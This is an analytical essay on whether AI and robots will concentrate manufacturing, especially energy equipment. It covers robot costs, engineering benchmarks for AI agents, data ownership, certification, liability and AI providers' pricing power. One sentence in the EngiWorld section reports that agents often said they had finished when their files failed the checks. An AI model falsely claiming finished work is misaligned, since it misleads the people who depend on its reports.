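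Manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025, according to the research firm IDC, cited in Sellers (2026), *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. About 70 percent of the 2026 shipments went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data, which leaves roughly 7,500 robots for real work.

The best-documented humanoid is Digit, made by Agility Robotics. It has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites in nearly three years, about as many as 11 full-time employees would work in that time. At a warehouse in Georgia, it has moved more than 100,000 totes, which are plastic bins for goods. At plants run by the parts maker Schaeffler, it moved about 25,000 with roughly 98 percent accuracy. If that means 2 percent of the moves went wrong, somebody had to deal with about 500 mistakes.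 At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months. Each of these robots did one task in one controlled area.

Robots do much worse in new surroundings. In September, Figure reported that its robots completed 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they folded towels, made beds and tidied living rooms. A model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed only 9 percent (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). That is rapid progress, but a foundry could not use a robot that fails at almost half of its jobs.

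Hours of operation can also overstate how much a robot does alone. O'Shei (2026) notes in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments* that powered-on time often includes operators stepping in, resets and pauses for overheating. The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT has proposed multiplying the number of robots by the hours each works alone and by its output relative to a person's. By this measure, 100 robots that each work ten hours alone at half a person's pace do the equivalent of 500 hours of human work, even if each is switched on for twenty hours. Digit's 65,000 hours can't be converted this way because they are total hours of operation.

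A robot's hourly cost depends mostly on how many hours it works. Agility charges $8,500 a month for a Digit, including software and maintenance, plus a $25,000 set-up fee. According to *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026), that comes to about $17 an hour if the robot works two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week, but $51 an hour if it works only 40 hours a week. Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, so the robot is cheaper only if it works at least 68 hours a week.

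This comparison assumes that Digit works as fast as a person, but Agility hasn't published the robot's speed. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Minevich (2026) reports JPMorgan's estimate that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At that rate, even the two-shift cost would be $34 for an hour's worth of human work, more than the worker costs. Agility is also far from profitable, with an operating loss of $140 million on sales of $1.8 million in 2025, according to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*.

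Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoid robots in full production in factories and supply chains through 2028. Tesla has just started building its Optimus robot on a production line, and Elon Musk says the company will need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That would be about a million a year from Tesla alone, while IDC forecasts just over 750,000 for the whole industry in 2030.

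Nobody seems to have published comparable results for robots on construction sites. This is a large gap for energy, because most of the cost of a gas plant lies outside the turbine, and building the rest takes a lot of on-site work. Construction sites are also harder for robots than warehouse aisles because they change every day.

### Robots for sale and robots kept in-house

If capable robots arrive and anyone can buy them, new companies will find it easier to enter markets where cheap design alone is not enough. Even with AI engineering, the turbine newcomer in the earlier example needed $2.02 billion. If $1.6 billion of that is for construction and equipment, and robots cut that portion by three quarters, the total falls to $820 million. Established makers could buy the same robots and expand more cheaply too, but they would lose much of the protection that the high cost of a foundry gives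 them.

Robot makers may prefer to keep their robots and charge for the work the robots do. Agility already leases its Digit robot rather than selling it, and Minevich recommends that robot companies charge for results. Leasing doesn't have to reduce the number of manufacturers, and it may help newcomers, who can return the robots if orders stop. But the owner of a leased robot can raise the fee or refuse to serve a customer's rival.

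As with design, the fee depends on competition. If one company controlled all the capable robots, and each cost it $5 an hour to own and run, it could charge a factory almost the $30.50 an hour that a worker costs. Several equally good suppliers would push the fee down towards $5.

Chinese manufacturers built about 95 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, so production is concentrated in one country, though not necessarily in one company. Even if many companies make robots, a single AI provider could supply the model that controls them all, and most of the $25.50 difference might then go to that provider.

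Some links between AI companies and robot makers already exist. Agility's backers include Amazon and Nvidia, according to Quartz (2026), although an investment doesn't give either company control over who may lease a Digit. Tesla develops both Optimus and the AI that runs it, and expects to start selling the robot to other companies around the end of 2027. Until then, it can keep the robots for its own factories.

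A company that kept the best robots for itself could design and build products without buying existing manufacturers. The effect on concentration would depend on how long it stayed ahead. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. The same arithmetic applies to companies. If one of ten equal turbine makers gained a two-year lead, it would have 31 percent of the market, and the Herfindahl index would rise from 1,000 to about 1,480. With a five-year lead, it would have 78 percent, and the index would be about 6,100. These figures hold only if customers would buy all the extra turbines. In practice, the price would fall long before output had doubled five times, so the leader would probably expand into other products, and its lead might increase its total size more than its share of any one market.

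### What would stay scarce

Whether companies sell robots or keep them, a power station still needs a site, fuel or sunlight, and a connection to the grid. The owners of sites, fuel and grid connections would gain from cheap construction, as in the last row of the table, and most of them are neither AI providers nor manufacturers.

Permits would limit power stations more than factories. Binder argues that if one US state restricts robots, factories will move to the next, and that competition between countries makes a lasting ban unlikely. This is plausible for factories that ship turbines around the world, but a city can't get electricity from a plant a thousand kilometres away unless several governments also approve a transmission line. The number of power stations built would therefore still depend on local approval.

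Robots could speed up some of the testing. If prototypes became cheap, a maker could run ten turbines side by side and collect 80,000 hours of data in eleven months. But robots couldn't shorten the years of service it takes to learn how a coating wears, and cautious insurers and power companies would probably wait for that evidence. A maker whose turbines have already run for decades would keep the advantage of its service record even if foundries like its own were no longer scarce.

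## Can an outside AI provider do a manufacturer's engineering?

An outside AI provider can take over a manufacturer's engineering only if its systems can do the work and it can get the knowledge the manufacturer has built up through tests, failures and years of production. Without that knowledge, even a very capable model may design a turbine blade that cracks in its second year. If manufacturers can combine their own test, production and service records with a model that anyone can rent, AI may do most of the engineering without any of it passing to an outside company.

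### Designing mechanisms that work

AI agents can now write programs that build detailed models in computer-aided design (CAD) software, but a machine that looks right on screen may not work. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested agents on 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, winches, alarm clocks and coin sorters. Each agent received a written request and had three hours to design a mechanism, try it in a physics simulation and revise it. The request didn't specify how the mechanism should work, so one alarm clock might run on a falling weight and another on a spring. To pass, a design had to complete its whole job in the simulation. A clamp, for example, had to close, hold an object and release it.

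Four models each tried every task once, and between them they solved 34 of the 46. The strongest, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks. All four did worst on mechanisms that depend on how parts touch, such as those that lock, slide or release.

Better testing made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 8 tasks in a simpler set-up, and 22 when the system turned each request into specific physical tests and reported in detail what had failed. The same change raised Grok 4.6 from 10 to 19. Grok reached 36 when it could make up to eight attempts and read the records of earlier ones, and a typical task still cost less than one attempt by Astra. The models did not change, so a manufacturer that knows which tests matter could get much more out of a rented model than a competitor that doesn't.

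The simulation treats parts as rigid, so it can't show whether they would bend, melt or wear out. Agents could also choose some physical assumptions that the task left open. Turbine blades fail mainly through heat, fatigue and wear, so an agent that can design a working winch may still be unable to design a blade that lasts.

### Using professional engineering software

Most projects involve several programs. An engineer may draw a part in one, calculate the stresses in another and prepare instructions for a machine tool in a third. In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,301 tasks that use 26 professional programs for designing parts, buildings, circuits and 3D scenes. They ran seven models on 306 of these tasks. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100. Only 3.6 percent of runs succeeded when a task required passing work from one program to another.

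The scoring is strict. On most tasks, an agent gets credit only if its files meet every requirement:

S = φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φₖ

Each φ is 1 if the files meet that requirement and 0 if they don't, so a single failure makes the score zero. This strictness is reasonable because a shaft with one wrong dimension won't fit, even if the other nine are correct. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 95 percent of the time would complete only 60 percent of its tasks. Errors also accumulate across the stages of a project. If an agent got each of four stages right 45 percent of the time, it would finish about 4 percent of its projects.

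When the goal of a task is an improvement, such as a lighter part, the design must first meet all the engineering constraints. It then gets a score between 0 and 1 for how good it is.

These results probably understate what the best systems can now do. The seven models did not include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, and each agent could see only its last 15 turns of work. But in most failed runs, the agent either reached the turn limit or said it had finished when its files didn't pass the checks. A manufacturer that used such an agent would still need engineers who can recognise a bad design.

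Manufacturers also need designs they can change. In an editable CAD model, an engineer can widen a hole and the surrounding geometry adjusts. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) tests whether agents can produce such models from text and engineering drawings. The company gNucleus AI released the benchmark's first version in May and its third in September, which suggests that such tests quickly become outdated.

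### Designing chips

Chip design is the field where AI has come closest to completing whole hardware projects. An AI agent designed a 1.5-gigahertz processor that can run Linux, and a later version took 80 hours to design a chip for running AI models, according to two papers by the Verkor team, both cited in *CHIA* (2026). Chips suit AI because engineers describe them in code, and software can check much of the design before anyone makes the chip.

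Skill at programming may not carry over completely to hardware design. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) points out that the parts of a circuit all work at the same time, while a program mostly runs one step after another. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) covers physical design, the stage where engineers decide where each component and wire goes on the chip. On its 353 tasks, 11 models were much better at understanding the concepts than at doing the work with real tools.

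None of these tests covers the process engineering that a foundry needs, such as choosing a furnace temperature and cooling rate for a casting. *EngiWorld* comes closest, with tasks that involve preparing instructions for machine tools. This is a large gap in the evidence because an outside company would find process knowledge the hardest to get.

### Prometheus's 12-hour designs

Prometheus says its system can do much more than these tests have measured. At a conference held by the news company Semafor on 17 November, Bezos said that some designs that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months now take the system less than 12 hours. The examples were analog chips, radios and valves, according to 宇航猿. If so, the system does in that time what would take one engineer 5 to 15 years, work that would cost $1.25 million to $3.75 million at $250,000 per engineer per year.

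宇航猿 does not report how Prometheus measured the time or whether anyone built and tested the designs. A 12-hour run could produce files ready for the factory, or a first version that engineers spend weeks correcting. The number of failed attempts also matters. In June, Bezos told CNBC that the system had run some simulations much faster than traditional techniques in internal benchmarks, but that it was premature to discuss the results in much detail.

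Valves and radios are also much smaller projects than the ones Prometheus talks about most. Bezos told CNBC that a new generation of jet engine takes a thousand people more than ten years. That is over 10,000 person-years, roughly 700 to 2,000 times the work that one of the 12-hour designs used to take.

Prometheus has also tested its system on the design of a Mars helicopter. An employee who had worked on NASA's Ingenuity, which flew on Mars in 2021, asked the system in a single sentence to redesign it. The system compared a four-rotor craft, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter with two rotors on one shaft, and chose the last, which is very similar to Ingenuity. It also calculated how wide the blades should be for Mars's thin atmosphere, and asked questions when the request was unclear. This is impressive, but NASA's engineers have published a lot about Ingenuity, so the system may have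 learned the answer from their work. A better test would be to have it design a new aircraft that engineers then build and fly.

The two trials at Blue Origin could provide such a test. GeekWire reported in May that Bezos said the tools will "help companies like Blue immensely", but neither trial has any published results yet. Bezos owns Blue Origin, so the trials can't show whether an independent manufacturer would trust Prometheus with its records.

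An unnamed early researcher at Prometheus, quoted by 宇航猿, doubted that one system can cover all of engineering, saying there is no such thing as a general engineer. Even if that is right, Prometheus could succeed in several separate fields. An outside provider would then engineer valves and radios long before it could engineer jet engines.

### Which data an engineering model needs

Bezos told the November conference that six of history's greatest physicists, including Newton and Einstein, would probably have no idea how to build a toaster oven. An engineer has to know how real materials and machines behave, as well as the laws of physics.

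Bezos described, for example, how experienced foundry workers look for cracks in X-ray images or scans of a cast part, add insulation to certain places on the mould and try again. Many factories don't have even basic digital monitoring equipment, so nobody records what the workers did or why it helped. An AI provider couldn't buy this data even from a willing foundry, and would first have to install sensors and wait for them to collect it.

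Other data are easier to get. The table shows who usually holds the main kinds of data for a jet engine and whether an AI provider could produce them itself.

| Data | Who usually holds them | Could an AI provider produce them? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations of airflow, heat and stress | Anyone with the software | Yes, by simulation |
| Strength of standard alloys | Metal suppliers, laboratories and published sources | Yes, with a laboratory |
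| Furnace settings and records of rejected castings | The foundry | Only by running a foundry |
| Results of full engine tests | The engine maker | Only by building engines |
| Wear and failures in service | Airlines, repair shops and the engine maker | Only after years of flights |

Bajaj said in November that Prometheus generates training data with its own physics simulations, which greatly reduces its need for manufacturers' sensitive records. The company uses these data to train neural networks that imitate the simulations but run much faster. Setting up a single conventional simulation can take days or weeks, so the networks could save a lot of time even if they are no more accurate.

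A network trained on simulations also learns their mistakes. Suppose a simulation predicts that a blade will last 20,000 hours, but real blades last 12,000 because the casting process leaves tiny pores in the metal. A network trained on a million simulated blades will still predict about 20,000. A few hundred measurements from real blades might correct it, but nobody outside Prometheus knows how many it would take. If a few hundred are enough, Prometheus could get them from one partner or run the tests itself. If the network needs the full history of thousands of engines, only the established makers and their customers can supply that data.

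Prometheus already gets some test results from manufacturers, as Hoffman reported, and it may soon produce more measurements of its own. In August, it leased a 9,300-square-metre industrial building with a heavy-duty power supply in Oakland, California, where it could run such tests.

### Who controls the data

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect manufacturers to keep control of their data, at least in machine tools. In November, Bezos advised companies with unique data never to share it, which gives their view some support. His advice is surprising because his company, Prometheus, collects test results from manufacturers, but it fits Prometheus's plan to rely mainly on data it creates itself.

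In 2025, the standard business terms of two general AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, ruled out training on a customer's data by default, so a manufacturer could use their models without helping to train the next ones. A provider that wants to train on customers' data has to negotiate for that right, perhaps by offering a lower price or a better model. The manufacturer can limit what the provider can train on, for example by excluding its furnace settings.

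Some manufacturers won't send their data to an outside company under any contract. Liparulo and Pierri (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling*, note that the confidentiality of component specifications often prevents hardware designers from using AI models hosted by others. They tested agents built on models that a company can run on its own computers. Working in a copy of a private electronics design tool, the agents had to create components, add ports and connect the wires in the right order. The stronger models made nearly all the correct tool calls, but their reliability varied with the task and the agent's setup.

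These jobs were routine and didn't involve original design, but routine jobs take up much of an engineer's day. If locally run models can also learn the harder work, manufacturers can automate their engineering without revealing anything. They would still miss what a provider could learn by combining many companies' records. This matters most to small manufacturers, so they have more reason to share their data than the largest ones, whose records an AI provider wants most.

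Manufacturers' customers, such as airlines and power companies, own the machines that produce the service data, and they may care more about cheaper repairs than about protecting the manufacturer's secrets. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected machines the right to get the data those machines generate and to have it sent to another company. A power company could use this right to have an AI provider predict when a turbine will need new blades. But the Act bars the recipient from using the data to develop a competing machine, and it protects trade secrets. An AI provider could therefore use the data more easily to win maintenance work than to design its own turbines.

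### What a jet engine has to prove

Even a provider with a good design and good data would have to show that the engine is safe. Bajaj told CNBC that proving a design usually involves years of building prototypes. Suppose an engine takes ten years, four for design and six for prototypes, tests and approval. If AI cut the design work to a few weeks, the project would still take about six years. Bezos and Bajaj think the whole process could eventually take as little as one year, but regulators would have to accept simulations in place of many physical tests.

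The US Federal Aviation Administration requires many tests, including a 150-hour endurance test, before it approves a new engine. A regulator could come to trust simulations that have correctly predicted the results of hundreds of earlier tests. The company with the most test results can make the strongest case for trusting its simulations, and at present that company is an established engine maker.

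Approval also depends on how a company makes the parts. The discs that hold an engine's blades spin so fast that the casing can't contain the pieces if one bursts. US rules therefore require a plan for manufacturing each disc as well as for designing it. If a disc is approved for 15,000 flights, that limit applies only to discs made by the approved process. Another manufacturer with the same drawing would have to show that its own metal, forging and heat treatment give the same result.

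In 1989, a fan disc broke apart on a United Airlines flight, and 112 people died after the plane crash-landed in Sioux City, Iowa. Investigators traced the break to a crack that had started at a flaw in the titanium. The flaw had formed when the supplier made the metal, so a better drawing of the disc would not have removed it. Airline inspectors had later failed to notice the crack.

The law allows one company to design an engine and another to build it. In the United States, a manufacturer can get permission to produce an engine under a licence from the company that holds the design approval. The European Union approves design and production companies separately and requires them to coordinate. An AI provider could therefore hold the design approval itself. It would then have to report failures, issue maintenance instructions and correct unsafe features for as long as the engines fly. This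 would require a permanent staff of engineers and a steady supply of data from airlines, so the provider would take on much of the work of an engine maker.

### Who pays when a design fails

A faulty engine part can cost a manufacturer far more than the part's design did. In 2023, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney found that contaminated metal powder could cause discs to crack, and airlines had to remove hundreds of engines for inspection. Its parent company, RTX, took a charge of about $3 billion. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about what the customer paid over the past year. Under such a contract, if an AI provider had charged $20 million to design a faulty disc, the manufacturer would have borne more than 99 percent of a $3 billion loss.

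A manufacturer that carries nearly all the risk will want its own engineers to check the design. An AI provider could accept more of the risk to win customers, but it would have to charge for this or buy insurance. A large, rich provider could afford the extra risk more easily than a start-up, so liability may also reduce the number of companies that can sell finished designs.

New laws could shift some of the risk to providers anyway. An EU directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software and the digital files that control machine tools as products. A provider that sold a defective file of this kind could have to compensate people injured by the resulting part. The directive doesn't cover an airline's lost business, which was the main cost in the Pratt & Whitney case.

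Most countries with nuclear reactors hold the plant's operator liable for an accident, whoever designed the plant. An outside designer of a reactor component therefore has less reason to fear a ruinous claim than the designer of an engine disc. But this liability gives the operator more reason to choose a supplier with a long record, and the regulator still wants evidence about the actual component, including its material and welds.

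Certification and liability protect a manufacturer's market position better than its income. Suppose an engine maker employs 1,000 engineers at $250,000 a year each, and AI lets it keep only the 100 who check and approve designs. Its annual engineering wages fall from $250 million to $25 million. The company still holds the approval and builds the engines, so the number of engine makers doesn't change. The AI providers' share of the $225 million saving depends on how many of them can do the work.

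## How the price of AI changes the number of manufacturers

An AI provider without competitors can charge a manufacturer most of what it saves on engineers. The way the provider charges also affects how many manufacturers can survive. If every turbine maker has to pay $50 million a year to use an engineering model, a small maker may not sell enough turbines to cover the fee. If the provider instead charges for each turbine sold, each maker pays in proportion to its sales.

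*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) includes both kinds of charge in a model of a whole economy. Athey and Scott Morton are former chief economists of the US Justice Department's antitrust division.

### Athey and Scott Morton's model

The model's economy has two sectors. In one, manufacturers each make their own version of a product and can use AI. The other covers everything else and relies on skilled and unskilled workers. A single foreign company supplies the AI and charges every manufacturer the same fixed access fee, plus a usage fee for each unit the manufacturer makes.

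New manufacturers enter until one more would make a loss. Their number is then

N = ((μ − 1)/μ) × αY/(F + φ)

N is the number of manufacturers and μ is their markup. Households spend a share α of national income Y on the manufacturers' products. F is each manufacturer's fixed cost apart from AI, which the model treats as a licence fee that goes back to households. φ is the access fee.

The formula follows from what manufacturers have left after paying for production. With a markup μ of 1.25, a product that costs $100 to make sells for $125, so the manufacturer keeps $25, or a fifth of its revenue. In general, it keeps a share (μ − 1)/μ. Manufacturers together take in αY, so their combined surplus is αY(μ − 1)/μ. Dividing that surplus by one firm's fixed costs gives the number of firms.

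Suppose manufacturers charge μ = 1.25 times their marginal cost, households spend a share α = 0.5 of their income Y = 1,000 on the products, and each manufacturer has a fixed cost F = 1. Households then spend 500, which leaves manufacturers a total of 100 after variable costs to cover their fixed costs. Without an access fee, the market can support 100 manufacturers. If the AI supplier charges each manufacturer an access fee of 1 and income stays the same, each has 2 in fixed costs to cover, and the market can support only 50.

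A market with fifty equal manufacturers is still far from concentrated, since the Herfindahl index rises only from 100 to 200. The effect is more serious where fixed costs are high. If the fixed cost F were 25, the market would have room for four manufacturers, and an access fee of 25 would reduce them to two, raising the index from 2,500 to 5,000.

The usage fee doesn't appear in the formula. Manufacturers add it to their prices, and customers spend the same total on fewer units, so the surplus that covers fixed costs doesn't change. But both fees reduce national income because they go abroad. In the example with 50 manufacturers, households lose half of the 100 in licence fees that they used to get back. If wages stay the same, income settles at about 947 and the number of manufacturers at 47.

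### Why capping one fee shifts the charge to the other

Manufacturers can refuse the supplier's terms and work without AI. Whether they do depends on how easily customers switch between products, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The markup equals σ/(σ − 1), so a markup of 1.25 means σ is 5. A manufacturer that charges 1 percent more than its competitors then sells about 5 percent fewer units and earns about 4 percent less revenue.

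Manufacturers accept the AI only if

(unit cost with AI / unit cost without AI)^(σ − 1) ≤ F/(F + φ)

When F and φ are both 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, and its fourth root is 0.84. AI therefore has to cut the unit cost, including the usage fee, by about 16 percent. A manufacturer without AI then charges 19 percent more than its competitors and earns half as much revenue, but its fixed costs are also half of theirs, so it does just as well.

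The supplier can raise either fee until manufacturers are about to refuse. Suppose AI halves the cost of making each unit, excluding the usage fee, the AI costs nothing to run, and income and wages don't change. The table shows the highest usage fee that manufacturers would accept at each access fee.

| Access fee | Highest usage fee, as a share of the old unit cost | Manufacturers | AI supplier's income |
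|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 67 | 212 |
| 1 | 34% | 50 | 212 |
| 2 | 26% | 33 | 203 |
| 3 | 21% | 25 | 192 |

The supplier earns nearly the same amount in every row, so a cap on one fee barely reduces its income. If a government banned an access fee of 1, the supplier would raise its usage fee from 34 to 50 percent of the old unit cost and lose about 6 percent of its income. The number of manufacturers would double, but their prices would rise by 19 percent. A cap on the usage fee could make manufacturing more concentrated. If the government limited that fee to 26 percent, the supplier would raise its access fee to 2, and a third of the 50 manufacturers would leave the market.

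Customers in the model like variety as well as low prices. In this example, the effects of variety and price cancel out exactly, so customers are no better off in any row than before AI, and the supplier keeps the whole gain. If the government held both fees close to zero, 100 manufacturers would sell at half the old price.

In textbook examples with a fixed number of customers, a monopolist keeps its usage fee low and takes its profit through the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton find that an AI supplier typically uses both fees, because a high access fee drives some customers out of business.

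### Limits of the model

All manufacturers in the model are identical, but in practice an access fee is much harder on small ones. A fee of $5 million is 10 percent of sales for a company that sells $50 million a year and 0.1 percent for one that sells $5 billion. The smallest companies would leave first, and large ones would gain their customers. The model also keeps the markup at 1.25 however few manufacturers remain, although turbine makers could probably charge higher prices if only two of them remained than if four did.

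The assumption that profits leave the country fits Germany or Japan better than the United States, where several of the largest AI providers are based. This assumption makes little difference to the number of manufacturers, which was 47 instead of 50 in the example, but it matters a great deal to workers. AI pushes some of them into the other sector, where their wages fall. If the AI supplier later raises its fees, prices go up and the old jobs don't come back. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm".

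For energy and manufacturing, the biggest gap is the assumption that AI reduces only the cost of making each unit. Engineering a turbine is mostly a fixed cost. Suppose design accounts for 0.4 of a manufacturer's fixed cost of 1, and AI cuts the design cost to 0.1. Without an access fee, the market would have room for 143 manufacturers instead of 100. But an AI supplier without competitors could collect the whole saving by charging each manufacturer an access fee of 0.3, and the number would go back to 100.

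Manufacturers also pay fixed costs that don't go to AI providers, such as the cost of connecting a model to their design software and retraining their engineers. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a 2026 workshop, reports that large fixed costs drive companies' decisions about automation. These costs limit the number of manufacturers just as an access fee does, even if AI providers compete hard.

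The model's most important assumption is that there is only one AI supplier. The MIT economist Catherine Tucker raised a related objection in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025) and explained it on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025). She argued that the harm depends on how AI providers end up making money, and that economists have often predicted this wrongly. In the late 1990s, people worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney for a place in its browser's menu. That charge would have been a fixed cost for publishers, much like an access fee, and would have reduced their number. Instead, advertising paid for most of the web, and publishing became easier to enter.

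Advertising is unlikely to pay for the AI used in turbine design. Tucker said that when companies buy AI, the outcome depends on how competitive both the AI providers and their customers are. Athey and Scott Morton would probably agree, so the objection is stronger for consumer chatbots than for manufacturing. Tucker also said that predictions about how hard it would be to enter the AI market had proved completely wrong. She notes in *How does competition policy need to change* (2024) that she has consulted for many technology companies.

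### Competition among AI providers

The number of AI providers has grown quickly. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of models rose from 22 to 453. Eight developers now offer the best performance available at some price, while three years earlier two did. A model usually keeps that position for only a few months.

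Prices have fallen too, with the OECD's quality-adjusted index dropping by nearly 80 percent over the same period. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), the economist Jason Furman notes that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 cost $20 in late 2022 and $0.40 by the time he wrote. He adds that staff move freely between AI companies, which spreads know-how.

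AI providers may still have market power even though their prices have fallen, because their costs have fallen too. If a provider's price drops from $100 to $20 while its running cost drops from $50 to $5, its price rises from two times its running cost to four times. Using AI can also become more expensive while token prices fall. The OECD warns that AI agents need far more tokens for each task. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price per token, the task costs twice as much.

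In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined what companies buy, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar intelligence, yet never accounted for more than 30 percent of tokens. Many buyers therefore pay a large premium for something that standard tests don't measure, such as reliability or support. OpenRouter, whose customers switch models readily, handles just under 1 percent of the market, according to Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*.

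How far competition lowers a fee depends on the manufacturer's next-best option. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers two cases. If another provider already has a suitable model, it will serve the manufacturer for little more than the cost of running that model. If a competitor would first have to enter the market, its fee must also cover the cost of collecting data. Suppose an engineering model costs $1 million a year to run for one manufacturer, and a newcomer would have to spend $20 million a year on data. An existing competitor would keep the fee close to $1 million, but the threat of a new one would only keep it below $21 million. Competing providers already offer general models, but a provider of engineering models that need private test data may face only the threat of new competitors for a long time.

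### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

A manufacturer can also use an open-weight model instead. In the earlier example, AI cut the unit cost from 100 to 50 before the usage fee, and a supplier without competitors earned about 212. Suppose a free model cuts the unit cost to 52. Manufacturers will now pay the supplier only for the further reduction from 52 to 50, so its income falls to about 15. Between 85 and 100 manufacturers can survive, depending on which fee the supplier uses, compared with 50 when it charged an access fee of 1.

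The free model has to be nearly as good for this to work. The research group Epoch AI, which once put the general lag of open-weight models at three months, now puts it at four, but the gap is larger for some skills:

| What the test measures | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
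| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | UK government's AI institute |
| Various skills, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various skills, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The results for furniture and cybersecurity come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. The gap is larger on private tests, which may mean that some developers train open-weight models to do well on the public ones.

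The lag of several months between closed and open-weight models matters a lot to a company that sells software in a fast-moving market, but less to a turbine maker whose project takes years. The open-weight model the turbine maker can download several months into the project should match the closed one it could rent at the start. The furniture test is the closest to engineering because it requires spatial reasoning, and the best score on it rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. But none of these tests covers casting or fatigue, where the lag may be much longer.

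Government policy could also weaken this limit on prices. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed a ban in a statement published by Anthropic, but called for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. He wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, stopping it would widen the gap and let closed providers, including Anthropic, charge more. Amodei gives national security as his reason and says protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal.

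### Lock-in

A manufacturer may find it expensive to switch models even if good alternatives exist. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies use only one model in a given month, and most of the others use a single model for more than 90 percent of their AI work. A speaker at the MIT workshop said that new models also take few users from other developers. When Anthropic releases a better model, for example, most of its users come from Anthropic's older ones. Customers may stay with a developer because its models suit their particular jobs, or because they don't want the trouble of changing.

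*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) gives reasons why a customer may depend on one provider even in a market with many. The customer's software may work only with that provider's model, and its data may be hard to move. More companies are adopting tools that send each request to whichever model is best or cheapest, which makes switching easier. These tools work well for questions with short answers, but they help less when an AI system has worked on a turbine for three years and keeps a record of why engineers rejected a hundred earlier versions.

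Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect AI providers to create this kind of dependence deliberately. They argue that the leading models are so similar that competition will push prices down towards running costs. At a profit margin of 5 percent, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that it may invest by the early 2030s. Providers therefore have a strong reason to sell products that are harder to replace than a model. The extreme case is an AI "digital worker" that holds so much information about a company's procedures that the company can't do without it.

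Suppose a turbine maker would have to spend $30 million to move its project history to another AI provider. Its current provider can then charge up to $30 million more than a competitor before the maker leaves. A new manufacturer has no history to move, so providers will compete for it with low prices and raise them later. Lock-in may therefore do more to reduce the profits of established manufacturers than to keep new ones out.

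Openness can have a similar effect. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a provider that makes its AI cheaper for customers to adapt by revealing more about it. Customers gain experience with the AI, which gives them a reason to stay. But the same information helps a competitor offer an AI that is easy to switch to, so the provider has to weigh the two effects.

Dismissing engineers also weakens a manufacturer's bargaining position with its AI supplier. In the earlier example, manufacturers could return to making their products without AI at a unit cost of 100. If they had dismissed their engineers and production without AI now cost 120 per unit, the supplier could raise its usage fee from 50 to 70. Athey and Scott Morton argue that countries likewise lose bargaining power if they give up skills that take years to rebuild.

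### The case for lasting concentration

The OECD calls the market for AI models highly oligopolistic despite new entrants. It expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because chips, cloud computing and data are so concentrated. Search engines and social media also had many competitors before a few companies came to dominate. Security concerns could also favour large providers, because a manufacturer that gives an AI agent access to its factory systems will want protection that a small developer may be unable to offer.

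The leading developers can also decide who gets their best models. If a developer gave its strongest engineering model to only one turbine maker, competition among the other 46 developers would do little to help that maker's rivals.

Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, warn that AI could become more concentrated through mergers along the supply chain and circular financing, in which a supplier invests in an AI developer that spends much of the money on the supplier's products. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to use Amazon as its main partner for training models. Such deals can increase competition among models by helping new developers pay for computing, but they also make those developers more dependent on a few suppliers. Gertz and Kilcrease consider it very uncertain how much of the market will settle for cheap models that are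 good enough.

Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* argues that companies that dominate chips, cloud computing or operating systems could also come to dominate AI, even if others have better models. They could refuse to supply a competing developer or block its access to customers. A turbine maker can get around such a block more easily than a consumer can, because it can buy directly from the developer.

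### How providers charge industry now

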